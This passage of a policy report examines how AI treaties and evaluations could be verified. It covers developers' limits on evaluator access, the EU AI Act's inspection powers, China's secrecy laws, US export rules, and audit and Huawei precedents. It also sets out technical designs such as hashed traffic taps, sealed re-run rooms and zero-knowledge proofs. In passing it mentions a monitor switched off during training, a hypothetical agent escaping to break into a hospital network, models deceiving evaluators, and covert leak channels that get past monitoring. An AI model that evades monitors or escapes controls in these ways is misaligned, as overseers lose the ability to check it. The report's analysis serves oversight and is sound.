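Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents the publication of rumours and accidentally disclosed secrets, but it works least well for matters missing from the records, where interviews are most useful.

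A developer has a legitimate reason to restrict access to internal conversations more than access to files. It can choose which files to show, but an internal message channel mixes safety discussions with information about customers, plans and methods. The developer may also want to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive explains the restriction.

Employees have to believe that they can talk safely to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were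 now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, employees will probably tell evaluators less after such a dispute. More than 200 researchers have signed the evaluators' open letter, which calls for protection from retaliation.

### What governments can demand

Most access in the United States still depends on the companies' consent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed on 29 September 2026, lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify who chooses the evaluators, what they may see or what they may publish. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

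Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had compulsory powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include large language models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could affect the whole Union, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with independent experts if it wishes. It can request access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

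Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete the data once they no longer need them. The deletion rule guards against leaks from old servers, like the one the IAEA suffered in 2012. The Act gives European authorities a legal route to an American developer's code, though American export law may limit what the developer can show. Companies accept the rules to sell in a large market, an incentive that arms control inspectors can't offer.

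China's Interim Measures for generative AI services also let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, and cover how companies handle and label that data, technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Some companies must also pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. So a Chinese official may be able to demand the kind of design information that Anthropic keeps from METR.

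The duties apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they seem not to cover a model that a company or ministry uses only internally. Zhao thinks that releasing a model's weights for download may not count as a public service either. China's rules also don't provide for outside evaluators to have a continuing presence inside a laboratory while it develops a model. A technical committee's safety framework calls for developers to validate safety during training and lists models that deceive evaluators as a danger, but it is non-binding guidance.

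### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China has announced anything that would let the other's inspectors into its AI laboratories or data centres. The furthest they have gone is to agree to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other, which both governments announced after Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026.

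The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and called the subject super intelligence, Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council expected it "in November 2026" and called the subject AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

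In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Countries can compare testing methods without showing each other a model. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The presidents' Shenzhen agreement on military AI that month also included no way to check compliance.

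Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was more cautious and said September's results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

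Triolo also said that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a useful warning would identify the network, the time and the way to block the agent. Chinese officials would also want to know which model was responsible and how it had escaped, partly to judge whether the attack was an accident. They would then learn what the model can do and where the company's controls had failed. American officials might learn from China's reply which of its hospitals were still vulnerable. The two governments could agree on a short form that left out the model and the method, but the side receiving it would then have to take the other's word that the attack was an accident.

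## Export controls and state secrets laws as barriers to foreign inspectors

If the United States and China went beyond warning each other about incidents and admitted each other's inspectors to data centres, their own laws would be the first obstacle. American export law can treat showing something to a foreigner as exporting it, and Chinese law lets officials treat commercial information as a state secret.

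### Looking counts as exporting

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export regulations, says that a company "releases" technology when a foreign person's visual or other inspection of an item reveals it. Conversations and exchanges of documents can also release it. Section 734.13 calls a release inside the United States a deemed export and treats it as an export to the foreign person's country. The rule covers source code but not object code, the form that machines run. BIS's *Deemed Exports* adds that U.S. citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status do not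 count as foreign persons.

Licensing depends on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An inspector who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, so an inspectorate could avoid some licences by choosing its staff carefully. But if she then explained what she had seen to a Chinese colleague in Geneva, she would release the technology again, this time to China. The inspectorate would therefore have to control what its staff told one another, based on each person's citizenship or permanent residency.

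### What a Chinese inspector could see

A company needs a licence for an item covered by the regulations only in some cases, depending on whether the Commerce Control List includes the item, where it is going and who will use it. The table applies the rules to a Chinese inspector visiting an American data centre in late 2026. BIS has not ruled on such a visit, so the answers are an interpretation of the regulations.

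| What the inspector sees | How the rules treat it | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A report that a run was under the cap | Hardly information for making or operating anything | Very unlikely |
| Published papers and open-source code | Outside the regulations | No |
| Rows of closed racks | A release only if looking reveals technology | Usually not |
| The developer's private training code | Covered, but the list has no general entry for such code | Probably not, unless a part of it is listed |
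| Design or manufacturing details of advanced chips | The list covers much of this technology | Often |
| Model weights | No separate entry since November 2026 | Not on that ground |

The broad exemption for published material covers unclassified technology once the public can get it, whether from a library, a conference or a website, without restrictions on passing it on. Some encryption software and files for making firearms are exceptions. Research that scientists intend to publish is also exempt, but it loses this status if a company decides to keep the results proprietary. A developer may therefore be free to post a method online, yet need permission to show a single inspector an unpublished method of a listed kind.

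Encryption also helps because the law does not treat a person as having received technology that they can reach only in encrypted form. The encryption must meet the government's standards, and nobody may have given that person the key. The exemption does not apply to files deliberately stored in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Encrypted checkpoints in a vault in Switzerland could qualify, but storing the same files in Beijing would count as an export even if nobody there could open them.

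A developer would probably not need an export licence to let an inspector query a model. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The developer could still need a licence if the model's answers contained controlled technology, such as instructions for building a listed machine.

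The inspector's employer also matters, because the regulations restrict what Americans may do for certain foreign military intelligence organisations, wherever the work takes place. If China sent an intelligence officer, an American engineer who helped with the inspection might need a licence even if everything shown was harmless. The Commerce Department's rules also do not cover classified information. A data centre that handled classified government work would have to keep that work away from any inspector without a clearance, even if the department allowed the inspection.

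### A control on weights that nobody enforced

For nearly two years, American export law had a rule written for model weights. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, recounts its history. Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required licences for exporting advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models, and most companies had until 15 May to comply. Two or three days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

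The control on weights applied to closed models, those with unpublished weights, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control did not cover open-weight models or any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still export closed weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The hypothetical run of 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations would have exceeded the threshold, so sending its weights to an inspectorate in Beijing would have needed a licence.

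Commerce stopped enforcing the rule but did not take the steps needed to repeal it, so GAO found in May 2026 that it was still legally in effect. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed both the list entry for weights and the provision that extended it to weights produced abroad on American-controlled chips.

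Model weights, the record a rival would most like to copy, currently have no entry of their own on the Commerce Department's control list, though details of how chips are made often do. A model built for a military purpose may still fall under the State Department's arms rules, and Commerce could list weights again. But the developer's own refusal, rather than export law, is now the main obstacle to showing commercial weights to a foreign inspector.

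The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. If a neutral facility in a third country used more chips than that to repeat parts of Chinese companies' training runs, it would be debatable whether it was providing computing "for" those companies, and its operators would want an answer from BIS before buying the chips.

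### An exemption written for inspectors

American regulators have solved the deemed-export problem for one treaty. Section 740.11 in the eCFR, *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, contains a licence exception for OPCW inspectors. It covers controlled technology that foreign members of an inspection team see on American equipment or at American facilities, or hear described. It also covers their use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience" gained in the United States.

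That last provision lets inspectors use what they remember when they inspect plants elsewhere. But the exception applies only if everyone strictly protects confidential business information, and it excludes samples that inspectors collect in the United States. An AI version could similarly let inspectors read logs on site but not take away copies of code, checkpoints or weights. The provision on personal knowledge would be harder to adapt, because a training method is worth more to a competitor than most of what a chemical inspector learns.

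The IAEA's exception in the same section is narrower. It lets American suppliers send goods and software to the agency's offices in Vienna, Toronto and Tokyo for use in safeguards, but it doesn't mention technology that inspectors see at a plant. This is probably in part because much nuclear technology falls under the Energy Department's rules instead. The chemical weapons text would be a better starting point for an AI agreement.

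BIS could write the exemption quickly. Its November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, and BIS invited comments afterwards. But BIS could cancel an exemption just as quickly, and a Chinese negotiator who had seen the AI Diffusion Rule come and go within two years would have good reason to ask for something firmer. Congress could also object, because GAO held that even Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was a rule that Congress could review and disapprove. An act of Congress, like the one that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law, would last longer but would need many more votes.

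### What Chinese law would require

China's obstacles are spread across several laws, most of which give officials wide discretion.

| Law | What it covers | What it would mean for an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, revised in 2024 | Matters of national security and interest that officials classify, including some science and technology | The host would need approval before showing classified records to a foreigner |
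| Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023 | Illegally obtaining or providing state secrets, or other documents and data related to national security and interests | The inspector and the employees who help would both need clear legal authority |
| Data Security Law, 2021, Article 36 | Data stored in China that a foreign court or law enforcement body requests | The host could not hand it over without permission from the Chinese authorities |
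| Rules on sending data abroad | "Important data", a category that regulators define | The cyberspace regulator would have to assess the transfer first |
| Technology export rules | Technologies on a government list, including some recommendation algorithms | The host might need a licence from the commerce authorities |

The 2024 revision of China's State Secrets Law also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A state laboratory's computing schedule could easily qualify. The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law is broader because it can cover unclassified documents related to national security. These could include a utilisation log from a data centre that serves a ministry, and nobody outside the government can be sure in advance whether the law covers a given log.

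This uncertainty has harmed people who thought they were handling commercial information. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over a database on China's oil industry that he had helped an American consultancy buy. His supporters said officials had classified it only after the purchase. An inspector under an AI agreement would need a written assurance that the authorities could not reclassify a log after showing it.

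Article 36 of China's Data Security Law may not apply to treaty inspectors, since they are not obviously a court or a law enforcement agency. It also requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, so it offers a route for access as well as a ban. In serious cases, a company that hands over data without the authorities' approval can be fined up to five million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence. The fine is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but Chinese executives are unlikely to risk the licence for a foreign inspector.

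China can add new barriers quickly through its export controls. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed the Chinese government's permission to include the algorithm in a sale. China's Export Control Law, which took effect that December, also covers Chinese citizens and organisations supplying controlled items to foreigners, much like the American deemed export rule.

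Inspection is still legally possible under these laws. China already admits OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants and IAEA inspectors to selected nuclear facilities. In both cases the government agreed to the visits in a treaty, and its officials escort the inspectors. A Chinese AI company that received a request directly from an American body would not have this government authorization.

### The audit papers

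The closest precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges, including auditors abroad. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers to judge whether the auditors had enough evidence to approve the accounts. These papers record what the auditors checked and may include contracts, bank confirmations and interview notes.

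China refused to let US audit inspectors in. A 2009 rule from its securities regulator and its secrecy and archives authorities required audit working papers to stay in China and provided that inspections should rely mainly on Chinese regulators. Beijing said the papers might contain state secrets. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of five large accounting networks for withholding papers, and the firms replied that handing them over would break Chinese law. The two governments signed a limited agreement in 2013 on sharing papers for investigations, but regular inspections did not follow.

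Washington lost patience after April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented sales worth about 2.2 billion yuan. In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government's position kept the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The count began in 2021, so the first bans were due in 2024, and more than 200 Chinese companies were at risk.

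The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. According to the PCAOB, it had three main terms:

- The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese side.
- Inspectors would see complete working papers with nothing blacked out, and could keep the information they needed. For some items, such as personal data, they could look but not take a copy.
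- They could interview anyone involved in the audits they chose.

China's securities regulator described the same agreement differently, saying the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators and conduct interviews with Chinese participation and assistance. Both descriptions can be true, since Chinese regulators could pass on the papers without choosing them, and each government could present the terms as a success to its own public. The work took place in Hong Kong, so Beijing did not have to admit foreign inspectors to offices on the mainland.

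More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November 2022, inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The PCAOB said the audits it selected included those of state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. In December it announced that it had received complete access. Its reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits it reviewed and three of the four by PwC. A deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence, not that the company's accounts were false. Finding deficiencies in seven of eight audits is fair evidence that the protections for sensitive data did not stop inspectors from doing their job.

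The PCAOB also used its access for investigations, and in November 2023 it fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million, mostly because staff at two PwC firms had shared answers to training tests. Inspections continued in later years, and by the end of 2025 the PCAOB had not again declared that China was blocking it. The arrangement remains conditional, because Congress cut the three-year limit to two in December 2022 and the PCAOB can start the count again whenever it loses access.

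### Why the secrecy objection gave way

The threat of delisting was the most important change. Chinese officials had raised the same objection for more than a decade, through lawsuits and negotiations, and then settled within two years of a law that set a deadline. The measures that protected sensitive data, such as letting inspectors read some records without copying them, had been available to regulators since 2002.

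But the threat worked partly because the objection was weaker than it sounded. Chinese regulators said in 2022 that audit papers do not normally contain state secrets. In April of that year, four months before the protocol, they proposed dropping the requirement that inspections rely mainly on Chinese regulators, and the revised rule took effect in March 2023. That China could rewrite its secrecy rule within a year suggests it was using the rule at least partly as a bargaining position.

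The most sensitive companies could also avoid inspection by delisting. Two weeks before the protocol, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would delist their shares from New York. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of compliance, but leaving also kept their future audits out of the PCAOB's reach. An AI agreement could not let laboratories escape inspection by withdrawing from a market, because those with the most to hide would leave first.

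A second dispute in 2022 followed the same pattern. BIS sends officials abroad to check that buyers are using American goods as promised, and in China it needs the commerce ministry's help. In October, BIS announced that if a host government delayed a check for 60 days, it would start the process of restricting trade with the foreign company. In December, it lifted restrictions on about two dozen Chinese companies after the ministry allowed the checks.

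In both cases the United States controlled something that Chinese companies wanted, and only China had to open its records. An AI treaty would require both sides to open up, and China has less leverage over American laboratories than the New York exchanges had over Chinese companies. Washington might use access to advanced chips as an incentive for Beijing, since the November rule lets it decide who may have them. The incentive would be weaker if Chinese manufacturers could make enough chips themselves.

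The audit inspectors' right to look without copying would also protect an AI developer less well, because an inspector can remember a training method.

### Source code in trade agreements

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, or algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using its software. The Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP, in force since 2018, has a similar clause, but covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

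These clauses contain exceptions. The North American text lets a regulator or a court require source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. An inspection of a named training run would probably qualify, but a standing right to read all of a developer's code might not, because the exception covers only specific cases.

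Source-code clauses matter less for an agreement between the United States and China, because no trade pact containing one binds both countries. They could matter if more countries joined and one required a foreign developer to hand over code before selling its models there. They would have little effect on a cap on training runs for models kept inside the company, because the company is not importing or selling anything. US support for these clauses has also weakened. In October 2023, Washington withdrew its support for one in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

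## Trusted intermediaries between AI developers and inspectors

Trade agreements limit when a government can demand source code, but a company can offer it voluntarily. From 2010 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, let a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examine the code in products it sold to British phone companies. The centre was a trusted intermediary whose staff saw the company's secrets and reported their findings to the government and the phone companies. For AI, researchers now propose intermediaries that consist mostly of machines.

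### Huawei's code in Banbury

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) under an agreement with the British government, which wanted assurance that the company's growing role in national infrastructure posed no threat. After a parliamentary committee reviewed the arrangement in 2012, the government's national security adviser recommended adding a supervisory board, according to an early report by the HCSEC Oversight Board. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) shows how Huawei and the government divided control.

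| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Ownership and money | Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget |
| Staff | The government vetted them to the level it requires of intelligence officers |
| Choice of products to examine | The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final word |
| Supervision | The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair |
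| Yearly check on independence | The accounting firm Ernst & Young |

The building needed approval from both British officials, who assessed its security, and Huawei's headquarters, which accredited it to hold all the company's source code, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019.

Huawei funded the centre but still received critical findings. In 2018 the centre, with fewer than 40 staff, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the phone companies. In 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board found only limited progress and left its level of assurance unchanged, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*. A year later the board credited Huawei with fixing every vulnerability the centre had reported in 2020, but saw no overall improvement in the quality of its software engineering.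 The board's members, including Huawei's executive, agreed on that report unanimously.

The centre's most basic difficulty was proving that it was reading the right code. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. To check that the two match, reviewers compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary used in the phone network. A different compiler version or build setting can change the binary even when the source code is identical, so the comparison works only if the manufacturer keeps careful records of how it built each product.

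By early 2019, Huawei had supplied four products for a test of whether the source code HCSEC reviewed matched the software running in British networks. The work had already exposed wider flaws in Huawei's build process, and the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that nobody could be confident the two matched. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei provided eight product builds that met the standard and promised to do the same for all its official phone network releases from that December. Until then, reviewers could not have distinguished careless record-keeping from deliberate substitution. An inspector who reads an AI developer's training code has the same problem, because that code may not be what ran on the chips.

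Ernst & Young's audit for 2020 found smaller weaknesses. Huawei delivered six of nine hardware requests late, and the letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and staff lapsed for a time that December. The board decided that neither had harmed the centre's work, but it was more concerned about a contractual matter that had, in practice, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. Late deliveries are one way a company that pays for its own inspection can slow the work without refusing access.

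Huawei kept supplying source code for a decade, which suggests that it was satisfied with how the centre protected the code. But the centre's findings were collateral information, because other countries also use Huawei's equipment and a list of its flaws would interest an agency that collects foreign intelligence. There is no public evidence that GCHQ exploited the list, but the arrangement depended on GCHQ not doing so.

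American sanctions did more than the centre's findings to end Huawei's place in British networks. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British arm on a trade blacklist. The listing also covered the centre, then one of the arm's business units, and the centre's productivity suffered until a new company took it over in November 2020. Washington tightened the rules in May 2020, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some products. The British government then told phone companies to stop buying certain equipment and to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. In October 2024 a minister confirmed that this deadline and another at the end of 2025 still applied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024).

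The public can no longer follow the centre's work. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that the board's annual reports have gone unpublished since 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* attributes the decision to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary. Both articles describe work continuing in Banbury. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since ended the oversight committee and points to "stronger departmental governance arrangements" as a replacement.

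### One question, from the cable to the verdict

Banbury was an intermediary between a company and the government of a country where it wanted to sell. Two rival states could not easily agree on a single group of vetted people. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system for this harder case in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft in which he invites experts to find mistakes. He assumes that the host government is colluding with all its companies to cheat, and that the inspector is a rival government trying to steal the host's secrets.

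Suppose an agreement allows companies to run only approved models, and a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The system would handle it like this:

1. The question enters a group of a few hundred chips through a monitored connection, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on the cable computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each batch of traffic.
2. A glass splitter sends the hashes to both sides. The host calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything extra.
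3. The host keeps the full traffic and writes a list of what each stretch of it contained.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and sends the selection into the data centre over a one-way link.
5. The host feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room on its own site. The room holds three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party.
6. Each cluster checks that the traffic matches the hashes, re-runs the model on the question and tests the result against the rules.
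7. The room releases a verdict only if the clusters agree. If they find nothing wrong, the verdict can be just the list of hashes that the inspector picked.

The customer's question, the answer and the model never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form. The inspector learns that a random sample of the host's traffic matched what the host claimed.

The host relies on its own cluster to catch the inspector's cluster releasing too much, and the inspector relies on its own to catch a false pass, so the room does not need a computer that both sides trust. The only equipment both sides have to inspect is the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, which contain no computing parts. An expert can check a glass splitter under a microscope.

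The three clusters still need fast AI chips to re-run a large model, and nobody can fully check those chips. The proposal therefore uses a small, simple computer to give each fast chip the question but not the host's recorded answer, and then to compare the chip's answer with the recorded one. A chip that an enemy has altered cannot fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer.

Re-running also has to produce exactly the same answer, or the host could hide information in small differences. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The host would therefore record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software and how it divided the work between chips. Only the batch size (the number of requests processed together) changes from moment to moment, and the host can record it as a single whole number. Cankaya has shown that software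 can reproduce these rounding errors for a model with about four billion weights, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

The inspector can check that a group of chips does not hold a forbidden model by filling all of the group's memory with random data and asking the host to return pieces of that data by a deadline. A host that had kept something else in memory would be missing some of the random data. The inspector learns nothing about the host's work, but the chips are out of service for the tens of minutes it takes to fill their working memory and the hours it takes to fill the disks.

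### Training runs and small leaks

A training run is harder to monitor than a chatbot because its chips exchange huge amounts of data. The monitored perimeter would have to enclose the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to sample very fast internal cables. Engineers do not yet know whether they can sample those cables quickly and cheaply on a large scale.

Cankaya also thinks that checking only the total amount of computation would not stop covert development, so his system records enough to identify each piece of work. The same equipment could then check compliance with many rules, and inspectors could re-examine old records with better software. But the host would have to store sensitive records for years. Verifying a treaty that only caps training runs could require much less data.

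The sealed room also needs better protection from leaks than the rest of the data centre. Cankaya thinks jamming and filters could keep hidden signals from the main halls below thousands of bits a second. That would protect the weights but not a page of training settings, which would leak in 24 seconds at 1,000 bits a second. The inspector's own cluster handles both kinds of secret in the sealed room, so even a few leaked bits matter there.

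One such leak is hard to prevent. The inspector's cluster could disagree with the others on purpose, and the missing verdict would itself be a signal. The design counts each such fault as one leaked bit and would limit how many the host tolerates. That count is too low if the cluster can choose when to fail. If it can spoil any ten of 1,000 checks in a year, its choice of which ten can carry about 78 bits, enough to identify the best of 1,000 candidates for each of seven training settings. Reporting results only in large batches would reduce the leak but delay warnings.

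Engineers have built or tested only parts of the system. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives several examples:

- The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network.
- Researchers at Rice University programmed a network switch to remove hidden messages from passing traffic.
- A prototype circuit withholds a processor's output until it has checked the calculation. Its design takes only 3,543 lines, short enough for engineers to verify mathematically.
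- Two researchers gave a language model readings of power use, memory and temperature from AI chips. In a demonstration, it could tell training from ordinary use.

None of these trials shows how the complete system would perform against a determined state. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He also wants it ready within weeks or months, which is ambitious because nobody has yet built the circuit that would clean the traffic leaving each tap.

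### Sealed processors and mathematical proofs

A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, serves the same purpose as the sealed room within a single chip, and the chip attests to which program ran there. The language-model auditor in *Agentic Witnessing* runs in an enclave. Programs in an enclave run at close to normal speed.

Relying on an enclave means trusting the chip's maker. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign intelligence agencies, or even their own. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any component that a microscope would easily find. Enclaves therefore suit a developer and a regulator who both trust the manufacturer, such as an American laboratory and a European official, but a Chinese ministry would have little reason to accept a result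 signed by an American chip.

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip because the inspector can check the mathematics on any computer, but generating the proof is slow. In the best measured result for a language model that Cankaya cites, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. If the chip sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, running the same pass takes about half a second, so generating the proof takes roughly 1,500 times as long as running the model.

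Random sampling reduces the number of proofs needed. As with random visits to an enrichment plant, the chance of catching a cheat depends on the number of checks and the share of false records, so a large data centre needs no more proofs than a small one. Cankaya's estimates are for a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers users' questions. A clean day is one on which every proof succeeded. The last two columns give the largest share of false records that could still have escaped notice, with 95 percent confidence.

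| Chips making proofs | Share of the fleet | Limit for a 13-billion-weight model | Limit for a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.28% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.028% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.0028% | 0.028% |

The last column assumes that the computation needed for a proof grows only with the square root of the model's size, as it did for zkLLM on much smaller models. Sampling also covers only the traffic that the taps recorded, so it would miss any work that bypassed them.

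The table covers answering questions, not training. If proof cost 1,500 times as much as the work itself, proving every step of a $500 million training run would cost $750 billion. If the square-root rule still held at two trillion weights, the ratio would fall to about 120 and the cost to $60 billion. Proving one step in 10,000 would then cost about $6 million, or 1.2 percent of the run. Peigné and colleagues are therefore right that proofs of training are conceivable, but only with sampling and only if the relative cost of proof keeps falling as models grow.

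Another limit of proofs is that their mathematics works on whole numbers, and making it reproduce a chip's rounding exactly is still an open problem. Standard proof systems hide the weights but require the developer to publish the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. Researchers have built a version that also hides the architecture and reveals only the model's approximate size, but it works on an older kind of network used mainly for images. Cankaya prefers the sealed room but would switch to proofs if they matured.

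### Leaving secrets with a neutral holder

Another option is escrow, in which a neutral holder keeps a copy of the developer's weights or code and releases it only on agreed conditions. Software companies already use escrow to reassure customers, who receive the source code if the company goes bankrupt. In an AI agreement, the holder could keep a copy of each model that passed safety tests, so inspectors could later compare it with the model in use. The holder could also preserve training records that a cheating developer would want to destroy.

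The obvious candidates for a trusted intermediary all have weaknesses. A neutral state such as Switzerland has experience hosting sensitive institutions, but it would have to defend the files against the world's strongest intelligence services. An international body would have staff from the countries with the most to gain from a leak. A commercial vault would be subject to the laws of the country where it operates.

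Any holder of several rivals' secrets would also be an unusually attractive target. Suppose five developers each deposit a model that cost $500 million to train. A thief could then steal $2.5 billion worth of models by breaking into one organisation instead of five well-defended companies. Russian officers were caught beside the OPCW's headquarters, although the OPCW held far less valuable material.

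The parties could reduce this danger by storing only encrypted files in the vault and splitting the key among three holders in different countries, any two of whom could together open the files. If each holder had a 10 percent chance of losing its part to a spy, and the thefts were unrelated, the chance that a spy obtained at least two parts would be 2.8 percent. Many governments would still find that too high for a complete copy of a frontier model.

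For most purposes, an intermediary needs only a hash of each file. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists, among the rules an agreement might contain, a requirement to deposit hashes of every checkpoint and its training data with an independent body. The developer would keep the files and could still destroy one, but a missing file would count as a failed check. Escrow of the full file makes sense only where inspectors could not accept its loss, for example after a serious accident.

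### Who receives the findings

An intermediary also needs rules about what it tells each government. A compartmented inspectorate would give each team only the records it needs to answer its own question, and would send governments verdicts rather than records. METR's embedded team at Anthropic already works under similar limits. If one person is disloyal, the damage is limited to that person's compartment. But governments have to accept verdicts they cannot check, and a pattern that spans several sites may go unnoticed.

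*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), also from MIRI, gives the two leading powers a much more direct role. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the United States and China would be the founding members of the council that governs the agreement, and the draft supports each country's own efforts to verify compliance. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

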